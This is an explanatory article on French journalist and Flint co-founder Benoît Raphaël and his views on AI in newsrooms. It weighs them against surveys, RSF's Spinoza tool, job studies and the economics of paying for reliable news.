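# Benoît Raphaël on generative AI and the future of journalism

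## Who is Benoît Raphaël, and where has he set out his views?

Benoît Raphaël is a French journalist and media entrepreneur. Between 2007 and 2012 he helped start three news sites for established French media groups. In 2017 he co-founded Flint, a company whose software picks out news articles and sends them to subscribers in newsletters. Flint also publishes Génération IA, a French-language newsletter about artificial intelligence, and he is one of its authors. He also advises media companies and gives talks about AI. All his known dated statements are from before November 2022, when ChatGPT was released. ChatGPT made generative AI, software that produces text, images or sound on request, familiar to the public.

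### From news sites to Flint

The dates of his career come from *Benoît Raphaël*, a speaker biography on the events site of WAN-IFRA, the world association of news publishers. In 2007 he co-founded Le Post, a news site that belonged to the Le Monde group and closed in 2012. He created Le Plus for the weekly *Le Nouvel Observateur* (now *Le Nouvel Obs*) in 2011 and co-created Le Lab for the radio station Europe 1 in 2012. He then worked with the regional daily *Nice-Matin*, where he launched a new subscription offer in 2015.

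Le Plus was a "participative platform", which means that people outside the newsroom, including readers, wrote for it. WAN-IFRA describes Le Post as a "web-based news site" and Le Lab as a "disruptive" one, but these descriptions don't show how much of each site's content came from staff reporters, readers or other outlets.

Thinkers360's *Benoit Raphael*, a profile in a directory of business speakers and consultants, has nearly the same text as WAN-IFRA's profile, including the same English mistakes ("innovative digital medias"). Raphaël or someone working for him probably supplied it to both. The two profiles are therefore decent evidence for dates and job titles but poor evidence for how well the sites did.

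WAN-IFRA describes Flint, the 2017 venture, as "a collaborative experience between humans and robots". The robots are named programs that each select articles on particular subjects. Outils froids, a French blog about tools for finding and monitoring information, reviewed an early version with four robots. One, also called Flint, covered general news; Gordon covered technology and finance; Yolo covered the environment and biotechnology; and Jeff covered upheavals in the media, from fake news to new business models. Subscribers chose a robot, received its selection by email and marked the kinds of article they wanted more of. The robots became part of Raphaël's public image. *Benoit Raphaël*, a short biography on The Audiencers, a site for the publishing trade, calls him an "éleveur de robots", a breeder of robots, and his Thinkers360 profile gives his title as Chief Robot Officer.

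Raphaël's start-up Trendsboard ran Flint at first. According to Outils froids, Trendsboard had developed around the late linguist Jean Véronis. It also worked with Condé Nast and the telecoms company Orange, and Raphaël's degree is in law, according to The Org's *Benoit Raphael*, a business directory entry and a weak source. His co-founder Thomas Mahier, Flint's chief technology officer, has the engineering background. The authors' page of Génération IA describes Mahier as a software engineer from INSA Lyon who had already worked on classifying and ranking information at Wikio Labs.

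Unlike Le Plus, which relied on people to write for it, Flint originally produced no articles of its own, so its newsletters depended on other publishers continuing to produce them.

### Curation, automation and generation

Curation means choosing and ordering articles that others have published. People have long done it by hand, as in press reviews on morning radio. Software that decides which items a given reader sees is called a recommendation algorithm. Flint's robots are examples, as are the programs that arrange social network feeds, although the two may serve very different aims.

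Automation means handing a whole task to software. A football match is a convenient way to see how it differs from the rest. The league's database holds the score, the scorers and the minute of each goal, and a program that turns those entries into a short report without a writer is automation. A newsletter that puts three newspapers' reports of the match in order is curation. Someone who asks ChatGPT for 300 words about the match from the point of view of a disappointed home supporter is using generative AI. (The categories overlap, since a newsroom can also automate a task by means of generative AI.)

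Someone still has to decide whether the match deserves a reporter, whether to believe the club about the striker's injury, what to check, and whether the story is ready to publish. Most disputes over AI in newsrooms are about how much of this editorial judgment software can take over without anyone noticing.

Newsrooms and platforms were using AI long before ChatGPT's release in 2022. *IA et informations*, a guide from France's national consumer institute (INC), lists summarising, translation, recommendation and moderation as jobs that non-generative systems have done for years, often without the public knowing. In *SpinozaAI* (2025), the press-freedom organisation Reporters sans frontières (RSF) argues that large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, are the first to affect the production of content, whereas earlier technology affected its distribution.

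"For the first time" is a little too strong because, as Raphaël has pointed out, programs were already producing match reports and election results from tables of data. But those programs depended on a table with known columns, while a language model needs only a request and will produce fluent text whether or not it has facts to work from. RSF's distinction holds up well enough if "production" means generating text in this second way.

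Most of what Raphaël has demonstrably argued concerns software that distributes articles, as Flint did in 2017, not software that writes them. A robot that selects articles can choose a bad one, or the same kind every week, but the article reaches the reader as its author wrote it. A program that writes can introduce an error that no reporter made, so an argument for selection software does not automatically apply to writing software.

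### The record of his statements

The only substantial account of Raphaël's views on AI and journalism is Mediaconnect's *The more chaos there is, the more we need technological tools*, an interview with Emma Alcaraz. The following list includes it and the two shorter sources that precede it.

| Date | Place | Subject | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probably May 2018 | Reply to readers under a review on Outils froids | Why Flint's newsletter stayed generalist | Before |
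| 6 March 2019 | Interview with the site Frenchweb, in the list kept by Thinkers360 | The algorithms of social networks | Before |
| Undated, probably late 2021 or 2022 | Interview with Emma Alcaraz, Mediaconnect | AI in newsrooms, information overload, misinformation | Almost certainly before |

The year of the first item is an inference. The review is dated 9 May, with no year, but its writer had been testing Flint for about a year and treats personal data as a topical issue, which fits May 2018, when the European data-protection regulation took effect. Below the review, a legal librarian complained that the robots' choices were too narrow. A commenter whom others address as Benoit, and who gives an address at flint.media, replied that Flint was generalist by design, to get users out of their "filter bubble", the narrow range of material people see when software keeps serving what they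 already like. He added that he was not sure it would work for everyone, which was why the team had put it online quietly.

The 2019 interview has a blunter title, "Les algorithmes des réseaux sociaux sont des délinquants de l'information", roughly "social-network algorithms are information delinquents". Raphaël makes the same complaint in the interview with Alcaraz, where he faults social networks for putting emotional content ahead of useful content. So he came to AI already critical of how social networks distribute information, several years before public debate turned to AI that writes text.

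The interview with Alcaraz has six questions. The first three are about what journalists can do with AI and what is left for them to do. The next two are about information overload and whether technology can solve a problem it caused. The last is whether AI will become indispensable to journalists, and Raphaël's answer begins "Yes, clearly." Software that writes comes up several times, always briefly. Raphaël mentions robots that produce articles, mostly for marketing, and an assistant that can summarise or start a draft. He says AI can also write poems and dialogues, but "it's not great at telling the truth".

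The interview most likely dates from late 2021 or the first part of 2022. Its introduction refers to the technology trends that *Forbes* anticipated for 2022, and Raphaël brings up blockchain and the metaverse alongside AI, as many people did in the months after Facebook renamed itself Meta in October 2021. Neither he nor Alcaraz mentions ChatGPT, which would very likely have come up in a 2023 conversation about AI and journalists. If so, his remark about poems and truth refers to the generation of systems before ChatGPT.

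The interview is in English but reads like a translation. Its closing credit, "Quotes gathered by Emma Alcaraz", is a literal rendering of "propos recueillis par", the usual credit line for a French interview. At one point Raphaël seems to introduce a list of poems and dialogues with "concerning automatic criteria", which makes little sense there. "Écriture automatique" (automatic writing) would fit much better. No French original has come to light. The general meaning of his answers is clear, but an argument should not depend on their exact wording.

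There is much less material from the years after ChatGPT. The obvious place to look is the newsletter Génération IA, whose authors' page describes Raphaël as an entrepreneur, author, speaker and journalist who specialises in the uses of AI and in the media industry. The page also lists Mahier and Flint GPT, a generative AI system that Flint's own team built and whose work, according to the page, humans supervise. An unsigned item in the newsletter could come from any of the three, so it is not evidence of what Raphaël thinks. The other contributors' entries on the page aren't evidence of his views either. For example, the conviction that good code is worth as much as clever words appears under Mahier's name.

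That description also includes the word "author", but the published biographies list no book. WAN-IFRA's page implies that he spoke at one of its events, but it gives no title or subject for the talk. No column, dated talk or book has been found in which Raphaël himself discusses generative AI after November 2022, so his opinion of ChatGPT and its successors remains undocumented.

### What he sells

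Raphaël earns money from the technology he recommends. According to its sales page, Flint sells companies a newsletter that they can put in their own colours and send to staff or customers, with robots choosing the articles. The basic package, for firms with fewer than 250 employees, costs €125 a month before tax and covers one user, ten robots, one newsletter and up to 1,000 subscribers. A larger package, with five users, 50 robots and three newsletters for up to 5,000 subscribers, has a list price of €250 and a promotional price of €190. Bigger customers ask for a quotation. The page is undated but seems to date from about 2022, because its menu of topics includes the metaverse and NFT start-ups, so the prices may well have changed.

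Flint's sales page is for businesses that want to follow their market. Flint says it saves a person four hours of monitoring, but does not specify whether that means each week or each month. It also offers customers more "influence" online and a way to "evangelize" their employees. Its case study is #JamaisSansElles, an association that campaigns for gender equality, for which Flint trained a robot called ELLA. According to Thinkers360, Raphaël is a founding member of the association. The sales page does not mention this, so a reader would take the association for an ordinary customer.

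Raphaël also advises media companies, offering what WAN-IFRA describes as "ready-to-launch strategies", and works as a keynote speaker. He co-founded Hub France IA, an association that promotes AI in France, and his Thinkers360 profile lists him as a "sponsor" of Microsoft's AI school in France in 2018. "Sponsor" may be a translation of the French "parrain", a patron who lends his name, in which case the role need not have involved money. His current position at Flint is less clear, because The Org lists him as "CEO & founder" but describes his time as chief executive in the past tense.

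When Raphaël answers that AI will clearly become indispensable, or offers Flint's "virtuous recommendation algorithms" as the alternative to those of social networks, he is describing the market for his own product. That doesn't make him wrong, and he did not hide his interest from Alcaraz, whose introduction presents him as Flint's founder. But the claims need support from people who do not sell the product.

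Raphaël's remark that AI is bad at telling the truth did little to hurt his business interests when he made it. Flint was selling a selection of articles written by people, so doubts about machine-written text did it no harm. The same remark would be more credible now that a generative system is among the authors of the company's newsletter, because it would go against his interests.

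## Which newsroom tasks would he give to AI, and which to people?

In the Mediaconnect interview, Raphaël would have AI transcribe interviews, pick out headlines or quotes, summarise, start drafts, proofread, and turn football scores or election results into articles. Journalists would still gather the information and create the story. He calls AI an "assistant", and his main reason for using it is to save time. If reporters don't have to write up match results by hand, they can spend those hours finding things out.

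Raphaël thinks AI does well enough at some "disposable content", such as personal development. The limit he sets is that AI is "not great at telling the truth". He gives no reason, but the usual explanation is that a language model produces words that are likely to follow one another, and a likely sentence can be false.

Elsewhere in the same interview, he also assigns AI to confirm information, spot misinformation and help with fact-checking, which seems to conflict with that limit. The two positions may be compatible, since a program could be good at finding the official table that contradicts a minister but unreliable when asked for the figure without the table. But Raphaël never draws this distinction, and an editor who missed it could easily give AI the verification as well as the typing.

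He also wants journalists to get "technical and scientific training". He argues that journalism lacks the scientist's method for establishing truth, because reporters tell a story while it is still unfolding. They are also prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to notice and believe what fits their existing views, and some are weak at science and data. He thinks these problems make information harder to extract than it was 20 years ago. He doesn't say what the training should contain or who should pay for it.

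### The solar parks of La Nación

Raphaël gives one concrete example of AI in reporting. The Argentine newspaper *La Nación* tracked the progress of a government renewable-energy programme by using machine learning to spot solar parks under construction in satellite images. He covers the project in a single sentence and does not describe the steps.

A team cuts the satellite images into small squares, and people label a few thousand of them by hand according to whether they show a solar park. The software adjusts its settings until its answers match the labels. The team then tests it on labelled squares it has not processed, runs it over the rest of the territory, and gets a score for every square. Someone chooses a cut-off score, which produces many false alarms if it is too low and misses parks if it is too high. Finally, people look at the squares above the cut-off.

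That last step matters because even accurate software can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose there are 100,000 squares, of which 50 contain a solar park, and the software finds 90% of the parks while wrongly flagging only 1% of the empty squares. It will flag 45 real parks and about 1,000 empty fields, so fewer than one flag in twenty is right. The flags are still very useful, since a reporter can look through about 1,000 squares in a few hours but could never get through 100,000. But a newspaper that printed them unchecked would be wrong about most of them. A reporter who doesn't understand why most of the flags are false is likely to trust the software too much, which is a decent argument for the training Raphaël wants.

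In such a project, the software produces a list of places. To get a story, reporters need documents and phone calls to find out which company won the contract, when it promised to finish, and why the site is still bare.

*La Nación* used AI to classify images, and its success is good evidence for using AI to search through more material than people can read. It is almost no evidence for letting AI write, because a wrong sentence in a generated article looks just like the correct sentences around it, while a wrong flag points to a spot on a map that anyone can check by looking at the picture.

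The example also fits poorly with Raphaël's own division of labour. He says AI does not replace information gathering, but finding out where solar parks exist is surely information gathering. I think his position would make more sense if he changed it slightly, to allow software to search while people establish what is true.

### A generative system among the authors

Nothing from Raphaël is on record since ChatGPT's release, so it is unclear whether he has changed his mind about jobs, drafting or verification. The practice of the company he co-founded is better documented, but it is weaker evidence of his beliefs than his own statements would be.

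Flint had automated much editorial work before it had any system that wrote. Its home page tells business customers that they can create a newsletter in a few minutes by defining its sections. Robots then fill the sections each week, and "all that remains" is to invite subscribers. The instructions don't include a step for an editor to read the selection before it goes out. Flint calls its newsletter for the equality association #JamaisSansElles "semi-automated", so a person was presumably involved, but it still credits the robot with choosing only articles free of "sexist bias". Deciding whether an article is sexist is an editorial judgment on which people disagree.

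According to the authors' page of Génération IA, Flint GPT combines several "editorial agents", programs that each handle part of the job. They process and analyse information, reason to produce "interesting and neutral" reflections, give sources for the arguments and add their own style.

An assistant that summarises or starts a draft, as in the interview, would leave a person most of the work of choosing what is interesting and deciding what counts as neutral, which is a large part of creating a story. But the description of Flint GPT doesn't mention it ringing a source or visiting a site. It works on information that somebody else has gathered, so the half of Raphaël's division that gives reporting to people still holds.

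The page describes Flint GPT's human supervision with the French word "encadré", which can mean that a person reads every text before publication, or only that people wrote the instructions and monitor the results. If a person reads every text, Flint GPT is a drafting tool that gets more credit in the byline than is usual. Otherwise, software is making decisions that Raphaël had reserved for journalists. Either way, the references help only if an editor opens them and checks that they support the text.

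### Where French journalists draw the line

Journalists in France divide the tasks much as Raphaël did, with two important exceptions. *SpinozAI*, the English edition of Reporters Without Borders' report on its research tool, Spinoza, includes an anonymous survey of 281 journalists working in France, run with the agency Econovia. Of these, 45% already used generative AI at work and 93% planned to use it in future.

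The respondents saw AI as a way to save time on translation, transcription, summaries and rewording. They were extremely reluctant to use generative AI to write articles or newsletters, synthesise voices or check facts.

| Task | Raphaël in the interview | Journalists in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribing interviews | Give it to software | Saves time |
| Summarising | Give it to software | Saves time |
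| Writing articles | Software can start a draft, or write up results from data | Extremely reluctant |
| Checking facts | Software helps | Extremely reluctant |

Some of the gap on fact-checking may arise because Raphaël was talking about AI in general, while the survey was about generative AI. A program that compares a claim with a database works differently from a chatbot asked whether the claim is true. The journalists' view of newsletters is awkward for Flint, which uses a generative system to help write its newsletter.

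In the same survey, 69% did not trust chatbots such as ChatGPT to provide reliable information. If both percentages refer to the whole panel, at least 62% of respondents planned to use generative AI but did not trust chatbots. A journalist can reasonably do both, for example by using a tool to translate a document without believing what it says about the news. One respondent called AI tools as essential as Word or a search engine, but said that the sources need checking every time and that it helps to compare several systems' answers. Comparing answers will catch some errors, but not those the systems share.

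The panel is not representative of French journalists. Nearly half had worked for more than 20 years, 62% were in newsrooms of fewer than ten people, and only 16% worked in television or radio. The report also dates from early 2025, so the 45% figure is probably too low for late 2026. The survey recorded journalists' opinions of chatbots, so their distrust doesn't show how often chatbots are wrong.

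However, the general pattern fits other research. The Centre d'études sur les médias (2024), a Quebec research centre, found that French journalists were divided over AI but viewed the prospect of algorithmic "super assistance" favourably.

Using AI to write remains contentious. Nick Lichtenberg, an editor at the American business magazine *Fortune*, writes with the help of generative AI. After *The Wall Street Journal* profiled him, some journalists reacted with anger or dismay, according to the Reuters Institute's *A viral profile made him a lightning rod for journalism's AI anxieties*. Raphaël's phrase "starts writing" would put him closer to Lichtenberg than to most of the survey's respondents, though how close depends on how much of the draft remains in the final article.

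### A research assistant that does not write articles

Spinoza is a fairly direct test of the idea that software can search while people establish the facts and write. Reporters Without Borders built it with an alliance of French news publishers and a technical partner, Ekimetrics, to help journalists cover climate change. About 120 outlets took part, including *Nice-Matin*, where Raphaël had once worked. At the first workshop, an editor-in-chief from a regional paper insisted that the project was not about "developing a robot that produces news articles".

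Spinoza uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant documents and a language model then answers from them. When a journalist types a question, such as how to limit the melting of ice, Spinoza rewrites it to suit each of its databases. The version for legal texts, for example, is about regulations. A search program turns texts into lists of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It then scores the passages in each database for their similarity to the question and selects the best.

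A separate agent summarises the passages from each database, with one handling scientific reports, for instance, and another press articles. A main agent merges the summaries and points out where the sources disagree. The journalist can read both the intermediate and final summaries and click through to the sources. The system is instructed to report when the databases contain no answer, rather than write one anyway.

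This design addresses Raphaël's worry about truth by giving the model less to do. The model only has to summarise a passage that says how much ice has melted, rather than recall the figure, and the journalist can open the passage to check it. The model can still misread a source, and the search can miss the best one, but these errors are much easier to catch than an error with no source attached.

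Reporters Without Borders judged the first phase a success and found that invented information was rare, but it gives no error rate and was assessing its own project. The first prototype ran on GPT-3.5, which newer models have long surpassed, so its weaknesses may be a poor guide to what such a tool could do today.

Early testers had a different complaint. The tool worked, but they found too little in it that was new or local. The team responded by adding material. The press database grew from 12,000 articles to 28,450, the news agency AFP contributed 964 items, and specialist journalists suggested reports they already used in their work. These additions made the tool more useful, but reporters and researchers had to find the information first, which lends some support to Raphaël's case for freeing reporters' time.

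Journalists also rewrote the tool's instructions in a test version that showed the effect of each change at once. They added conditions that separated local from national information, because the model sometimes confused places. The journalists had to be able to tell good answers from bad ones, but they didn't need to be engineers.

Thierry Watine, a professor at Université Laval in Quebec, describes a similar skill in ULaval nouvelles' *Intelligence artificielle et journalisme* (2024). He complains that people try ChatGPT once or twice and then judge it, when they should keep questioning and correcting it. He argues that good questions are the foundation of journalism anyway. He is right that persistence often gets a better answer, but someone still has to verify that answer, and the scientific and data training that Raphaël asks for seems more useful for this than practice in writing prompts.

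### What happens to the time saved

The most serious objection to Raphaël's plan is that reporters may never get the time AI saves. Checking its output may use up that time, or the owner may use the savings to cut costs.

Drafting software saves more time for reporters who already know the story than for those who use it instead of finding out the facts, because someone has to check the draft. In a hypothetical case, a reporter needs 40 minutes to write a short article, and software drafts it in one. If the draft contains 15 factual claims and each takes two minutes to verify, the reporter saves nine minutes, before making any corrections. If the reporter gathered the facts personally and can check each claim against notes in 20 seconds, the saving is 34 minutes.

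By this measure, Raphaël's best example is football results. An editor can check the template and the data feed once and then publish hundreds of reports. Transcription is also a good example, because a reporter only has to listen again to the passages that will appear in print. His remark that journalists no longer need to take notes is more doubtful, because taking notes is also how many reporters decide, during the conversation, what matters and what to ask next. Several Spinoza users said that the tool saved them time on research or was good for finding figures, but the tool's makers chose these testimonials, and the report includes no measurement of hours saved.

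He finds the question of jobs harder. If AI saves a ten-person desk a tenth of its working time, the owner can either get one more person's worth of reporting or cut one job. In the survey by Reporters Without Borders, 83% of respondents feared that AI would lead to job losses or less work for freelancers. Freelancers are particularly exposed because an editor can stop commissioning them without announcing redundancies.

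The French broadcasting industry's joint commission on jobs and training, CPNEF de l'audiovisuel (2025), had the consultancy BearingPoint study journalism and AI in more detail between October 2024 and January 2025. The consultants held two workshops and interviewed 26 people, including journalists, union representatives, teachers and heads of news. In the study's summary, AFDAS (2025), the training body that supported the work, expects partial automation to "augment" reporters and data journalists, but anticipates job cuts where software takes over nearly all of a job's activities.

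So the same technology could help a reporter and eliminate the job of someone who only does tasks on Raphaël's list. Early predictions after ChatGPT's release were similar. One expert quoted by Dawn (2023) thought AI tools were already replacing people on sports reports and financial results, but did not expect job losses in analytical or high-end reporting. These are expectations, and 26 interviews cannot establish how many jobs have been lost. They do suggest that some people in the profession could lose their jobs even if "AI doesn't replace journalism" as a whole.

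Raphaël has made no known reply to either half of the objection. In the interview he assumes that time saved on routine work will go into reporting, and he doesn't discuss what would make an owner spend it that way. A union agreement might do so. But researchers at Obvia, a Quebec observatory on AI and society, found in *L'IA générative et la profession de journaliste* (2025) that having a union did not yet seem to significantly affect whether journalists adopted generative AI. They took this as a sign that unions were still working out their own position. The finding concerns adoption, not job cuts, so it leaves open whether unions could protect reporting posts once owners start counting the hours saved.

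## Can AI help readers find reliable news, and who would pay for it?

In the Mediaconnect interview, Raphaël says information overload is the main problem Flint is meant to solve. He thinks technology created the problem and better technology can fix it. He says much less about who should pay for reliable news, although he worked on that question at *Nice-Matin*.

### From abundance to mistrust

Raphaël argues that the internet brought a wealth of content, while search engines brought forward rarely heard voices and helped users publish more. In his view, this abundance became noise, which stops people from thinking. That triggers cognitive biases, especially confirmation bias, and makes people easier to mislead. The noise also causes stress, which leads to disorder, and trust in the media falls. He thinks abundance also creates mistrust by forcing media to compete with one another.

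The start of the chain is roughly right, although search engines were a response to abundance as well as a cause of it. Flint's *Algorithmes, intelligence artificielle*, an unsigned explainer, cites the sociologist Dominique Cardon, who thinks algorithms multiplied because people were producing more data than they could navigate.

Raphaël goes too far when he claims that "the more information we have, the less we know". Suppose a reader has time for six articles a day. If 20 appear and five are good, a random choice of six will include 1.5 good ones on average. If 2,000 appear and 100 are good, the average falls to 0.3, even though there are 20 times as many good articles. The larger supply leaves readers worse off if they select poorly, but they could be much better off with good selection. This claim is weaker than Raphaël's, but it is a better argument for a product like Flint.

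The evidence that overload damages attention is also thin. According to Flint's *Quand “nourrir” le cerveau menace l’attention*, another unsigned text, a Microsoft study "proved" that the average attention span had fallen from 12 seconds in 2000 to eight. It also cites Philippe Vernier, a research director at France's national research centre, who warns that the study was not scientific but agrees that attention has weakened.

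The link from overload to misinformation is the weakest. Confirmation bias can occur without overload, since a person with one newspaper can believe only the articles that suit them. *La lutte contre les informations toxiques à l’ère numérique* (2026), from France's Académie des technologies, puts more of the blame on distribution, arguing that digital networks, recommendation algorithms and some uses of AI amplify false or manipulative content, which weakens trust and polarises society. *Generative AI & Misinformation* (2024), from Sorbonne University's AI centre, SCAI, gives a commercial reason: platforms earn advertising revenue by capturing attention, and false content is generally more attractive than the truth.

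If so, changing what the software rewards could have a large effect, unlike reducing the amount of information. This weakens Raphaël's diagnosis but supports his remedy. However, these are expert judgments, and the effect of recommendation algorithms is hard to isolate because people who already believe a false story tend to look for more like it, which the software then shows them. Belief and exposure therefore rise together, whichever came first.

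Technomedia's *Les jeunes font confiance aux journalistes, mais hésitent à le devenir* (2026) reports on a survey of 812 people aged 15 to 20, run in October 2026 by the video news outlet Brut and the student magazine *L'Étudiant*. Journalists were among the people that 66% of respondents trusted most for news, compared with 14% for TikTok and Instagram influencers. Only experts ranked higher, at 72%. On Raphaël's account, this age group should be among the most mistrustful, because they have lived with overload all their lives.

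The survey result fits poorly with the "general mistrust" Raphaël describes, though the respondents came from the magazine's own panel, and a single survey cannot show whether trust is rising or falling. People can also trust journalists more than influencers without trusting the media very much.

### A machine against a machine

Raphaël compares his remedy to Alan Turing's work in the Second World War. As he tells it, the Germans used a machine called Enigma to produce an indecipherable code, and Turing created the first computer to break it.

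The history is imprecise. Polish mathematicians broke Enigma in 1932 and built machines to attack it before the war. Turing's machine, the bombe, was an electromechanical device built only to narrow down the possible Enigma settings. Colossus is a much stronger candidate for the first programmable electronic computer, but the engineer Tommy Flowers designed it, and the British used it against a different German cipher, Lorenz.

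These errors don't weaken Raphaël's general point. The web has far too many articles for people to read, just as Enigma had far too many settings to try by hand.

A more important difference is that the codebreakers could tell when they had succeeded. They guessed a phrase that a message probably contained, such as part of a weather report, and the bombe searched for settings consistent with the guess. When they tried those settings on the message, the correct settings produced readable German. There is no comparable test for whether software has picked the right news article, so someone has to decide what counts as right, and people will disagree.

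Raphaël doesn't mention that opponents adapt, which is where the comparison works better. In 1942 the German navy added a fourth rotor to the Enigma machines on its U-boats, and the British could not read most of their messages for about ten months. Publishers and propagandists also change what they produce once they know what an algorithm favours. According to Flint's explainer, people can see counts of likes and shares, so they adjust their behaviour to them and sometimes manipulate them.

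### How Flint chooses articles

Raphaël calls Flint's recommendation algorithms "virtuous" because, unlike those of social networks, they do not put emotional content ahead of useful content. According to Flint's sales page, *Smart newsletters for smart businesses*, the software analyses the behaviour of more than 21,000 experts, whom Flint identifies by profession and field. It then uses machine learning to predict the best articles in a given field and ranks them for the newsletter. Customers can create a robot with their own topics and "quality criteria" and improve its choices by approving articles on a training platform. They can also edit the selection or add their own material.

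Flint doesn't specify which behaviour it analyses. Presumably it includes the articles that experts share, so a report that many cybersecurity specialists share would score highly for a cybersecurity newsletter. Social networks also predict from past behaviour. The main difference is that Flint gives weight to specialists, which should filter out a lot of rubbish. But specialists get angry and follow fashions too, and an article can be popular among them because it confirms what they already think.

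A subscriber's own feedback can be just as ambiguous. The early version that Outils Froids reviewed had "like" and "dislike" buttons under each article. When the robot sent the reviewer a story about an Egyptian blogger arrested for defending atheism, he disliked the news but clicked "like" because he wanted more stories of that kind. A subscriber who took the buttons literally would have clicked "dislike" and trained the robot to leave out bad news.

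In a year of testing, the reviewer found something worth clicking on nearly every day. The legal librarian who commented below the review was much less happy after three weeks of active testing. He gave it two out of five for its sources, two for relevance and one for unexpected discoveries, and said he was satisfied with about 30 Twitter accounts and a small professional network. Only a few information professionals described their experiences, and the product was at an early stage, so their accounts show only that it suited some people better than others.

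Flint also has two conflicting aims. Raphaël's Thinkers360 profile presents it as a way to "free us from our filter bubble", while his biography on The Audiencers calls it "hyper-personalised". The more closely a newsletter follows a subscriber's clicks, the less often it will include something the subscriber would never have chosen. A generalist robot, which Raphaël defended in his reply to the librarian, avoids some of this problem but is less useful to a specialist.

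Flint's newsletter for the equality association #JamaisSansElles raises the question of who decides what is useful. The association, whose charter BNP Paribas, Microsoft and three ministries had signed, wanted to send the best articles on gender equality to the thousands of people who spread its message. It helped Flint train the robot ELLA to select the articles.

Suppose a newspaper reports that quotas for women on company boards have done little to raise other women's pay. One trainer might mark the article as useful evidence and another as an attack on equality. If a reporter found a large pay gap at a company that signed the charter, the association might prefer not to send that story to its supporters. The articles ELLA selected would depend on how the trainers marked articles like these, and subscribers would see only the selected ones.

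A campaign group can reasonably choose its own reading list, but a robot that campaigners train to serve their supporters could easily strengthen the confirmation bias that Raphaël wants to reduce. Flint's case study includes no examples of articles that ELLA rejected, and such examples would be the best way to judge ELLA's criteria.

Flint's explainer quotes the computer scientist Tiphaine Viard, who complains that people take "algorithm" to mean a black box that makes decisions by itself, when people have written those decisions into it. People also make the decisions behind a "virtuous" algorithm: Flint chooses the experts, the customer chooses the topics and criteria, and the trainers mark the articles.

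Overload also has remedies other than software. Sauvajol-Rialland (2014), writing about overload at work, recommends changes in working methods and collective rules as well as technology, with support from senior management. A firm might agree to send fewer emails. A Flint newsletter reduces overload if it replaces an hour of searching, but adds to it if the customer never asked for the newsletter.

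### When noise costs almost nothing

Generative AI makes Raphaël's problem worse because it lets anyone produce plausible text and images very cheaply. At a public event described in *Disinformation 2.0 in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, from the Quebec AI institute Mila, the researcher Jean-François Godbout and the journalist Pascal Lapointe discussed a move from "artisanal" fakes to industrial production. Rumours and propaganda are centuries old, but they used to take more work to make. *Manufacturing "realities"*, an article from the Université du Québec à Montréal, adds that twentieth-century propaganda offered simple stories to a mass audience, while AI can tailor disinformation to individuals on a very large scale. Personalisation, one of Flint's selling points, can therefore also be used to deceive readers.

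Of the 2,000 articles in the earlier example, 100 are good. If a filter keeps 90% of the good articles and lets through 5% of the bad ones, it passes 90 good articles and 95 bad ones, so about half of what the reader gets is good. If machines then add 8,000 poor articles, the same filter passes 90 good articles and 495 bad ones, and the good share falls to 15%. To bring that share back to half, the filter would have to let through only about 1% of bad articles instead of 5%.

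Flint's reliance on experts gives it some protection. If its software considers only articles that known specialists have shared, most of the 8,000 new ones never reach it. This is probably the best argument for Flint's approach now that AI can write articles, but Flint has to know that its experts are real people who read an article before they share it. Filtering articles by their text alone is harder, because fluent writing no longer shows that someone took trouble over it.

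Raphaël is not known to have answered this objection since ChatGPT's release. In the Mediaconnect interview, he mentioned robots that wrote marketing articles but did not connect them with the overload he was describing.

### Needing journalism and paying for it

Raphaël told Mediaconnect that he was "rather optimistic" about journalism because, with so much fake news about, "we've never needed it more". The need may well be real, but people can benefit from reporting without paying for it. If a local paper spends €10,000 finding out that a bridge is unsafe and the town then repairs it, everyone who drives across benefits, including people who have never bought the paper. Other outlets can also report the finding for almost nothing.

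The economist Françoise Benhamou (2026) argues in *Alors que le coût de l’information progresse* that news is expensive to produce, that many media outlets struggle to earn money from it, and that AI and fragmented audiences make their position more uncertain.

Some publishers do make money from readers' need for reliable news. Mediapart, a French investigative site without advertising, has more than 245,000 subscribers and annual revenue of around €25 million, according to Nieman Reports' *France's Independent Press Fights Back*. That is about €100 per subscriber. But Mediapart sells investigations that readers can't easily get elsewhere, while a regional paper also has to cover council meetings and road closures.

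Raphaël's own practical answer was the subscription offer at *Nice-Matin*. The regional group had filed for bankruptcy in 2014, and its employees bought it with help from more than €400,000 in crowdfunding and money from the businessman Bernard Tapie. According to WAN-IFRA, the new management then hired Raphaël as a consultant to build a digital business. The group had no digital team and he had no budget to hire one, so he recruited about 20 people from other departments, all with little or no experience of digital publishing. Google later provided €600,000.

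The paid service, #monjournal, began as a test in December 2015 at €9.90 a month. Five reporters worked on "solutions journalism", which covers possible responses to a problem as well as the problem itself. Each month the journalists proposed three topics and subscribers voted for one, so subscribers knew how the topic had been chosen. The reporters then produced 10 to 30 articles about it. Subscribers could also meet at events every two weeks. WAN-IFRA's account does not mention AI.

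After a year and a half, the offer had 7,000 digital subscribers. At full price they would bring in about €830,000 a year, which should be enough for five reporters but is small for a group with three daily newspapers. The group reported nearly €3 million in web revenue for 2016, a third of it from subscriptions. That third, nearly €1 million, is slightly more than the 7,000 subscribers would pay in a full year, so it probably includes other subscriptions, such as bundles with the printed paper.

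Raphaël's Thinkers360 profile credits the offer with "+250% subscriptions in 2 years", which would mean three and a half times as many as before. This is his own claim, and neither WAN-IFRA nor Solutions Journalism Network's *Sojo entrepreneurship* (2017), which repeats the figure of 7,000, gives a starting number to check it against. WAN-IFRA's very similar speaker biography of him omits the percentage.

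Even with subscriptions, *Nice-Matin* also still relied on advertising. Since 2021 the group has worked with local influencers to attract different advertisers and increase its revenue and traffic, according to The Fix's *How one French publisher boosted revenue and traffic*.

### Answers that replace visits

Many readers used to reach news sites through a search engine, and publishers earned money from those visits through advertising or subscriptions. Google's AI Overviews now put a machine-written answer above the links. GESTE (2025), a French association of online publishers, warns that such answers replace clicks on the links. Raphaël has made no known statement on search traffic, these summaries or licensing articles to AI companies, and he doesn't discuss subscriptions in the Mediaconnect interview.

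Bérengère Farcot of the Swiss daily *Le Temps* told mind Media (2026) that the newspaper's click-through rate from Google searches about the news has fallen by 40% since AI Overviews arrived in March 2025. Its total audience has stayed stable, because search is only one way to reach a newspaper. If visits from Google fell by 40%, a site that gets 30% of its visits from Google would lose 12% of its traffic, which an app or a newsletter might make up, while a site that gets 70% from Google would lose 28%.

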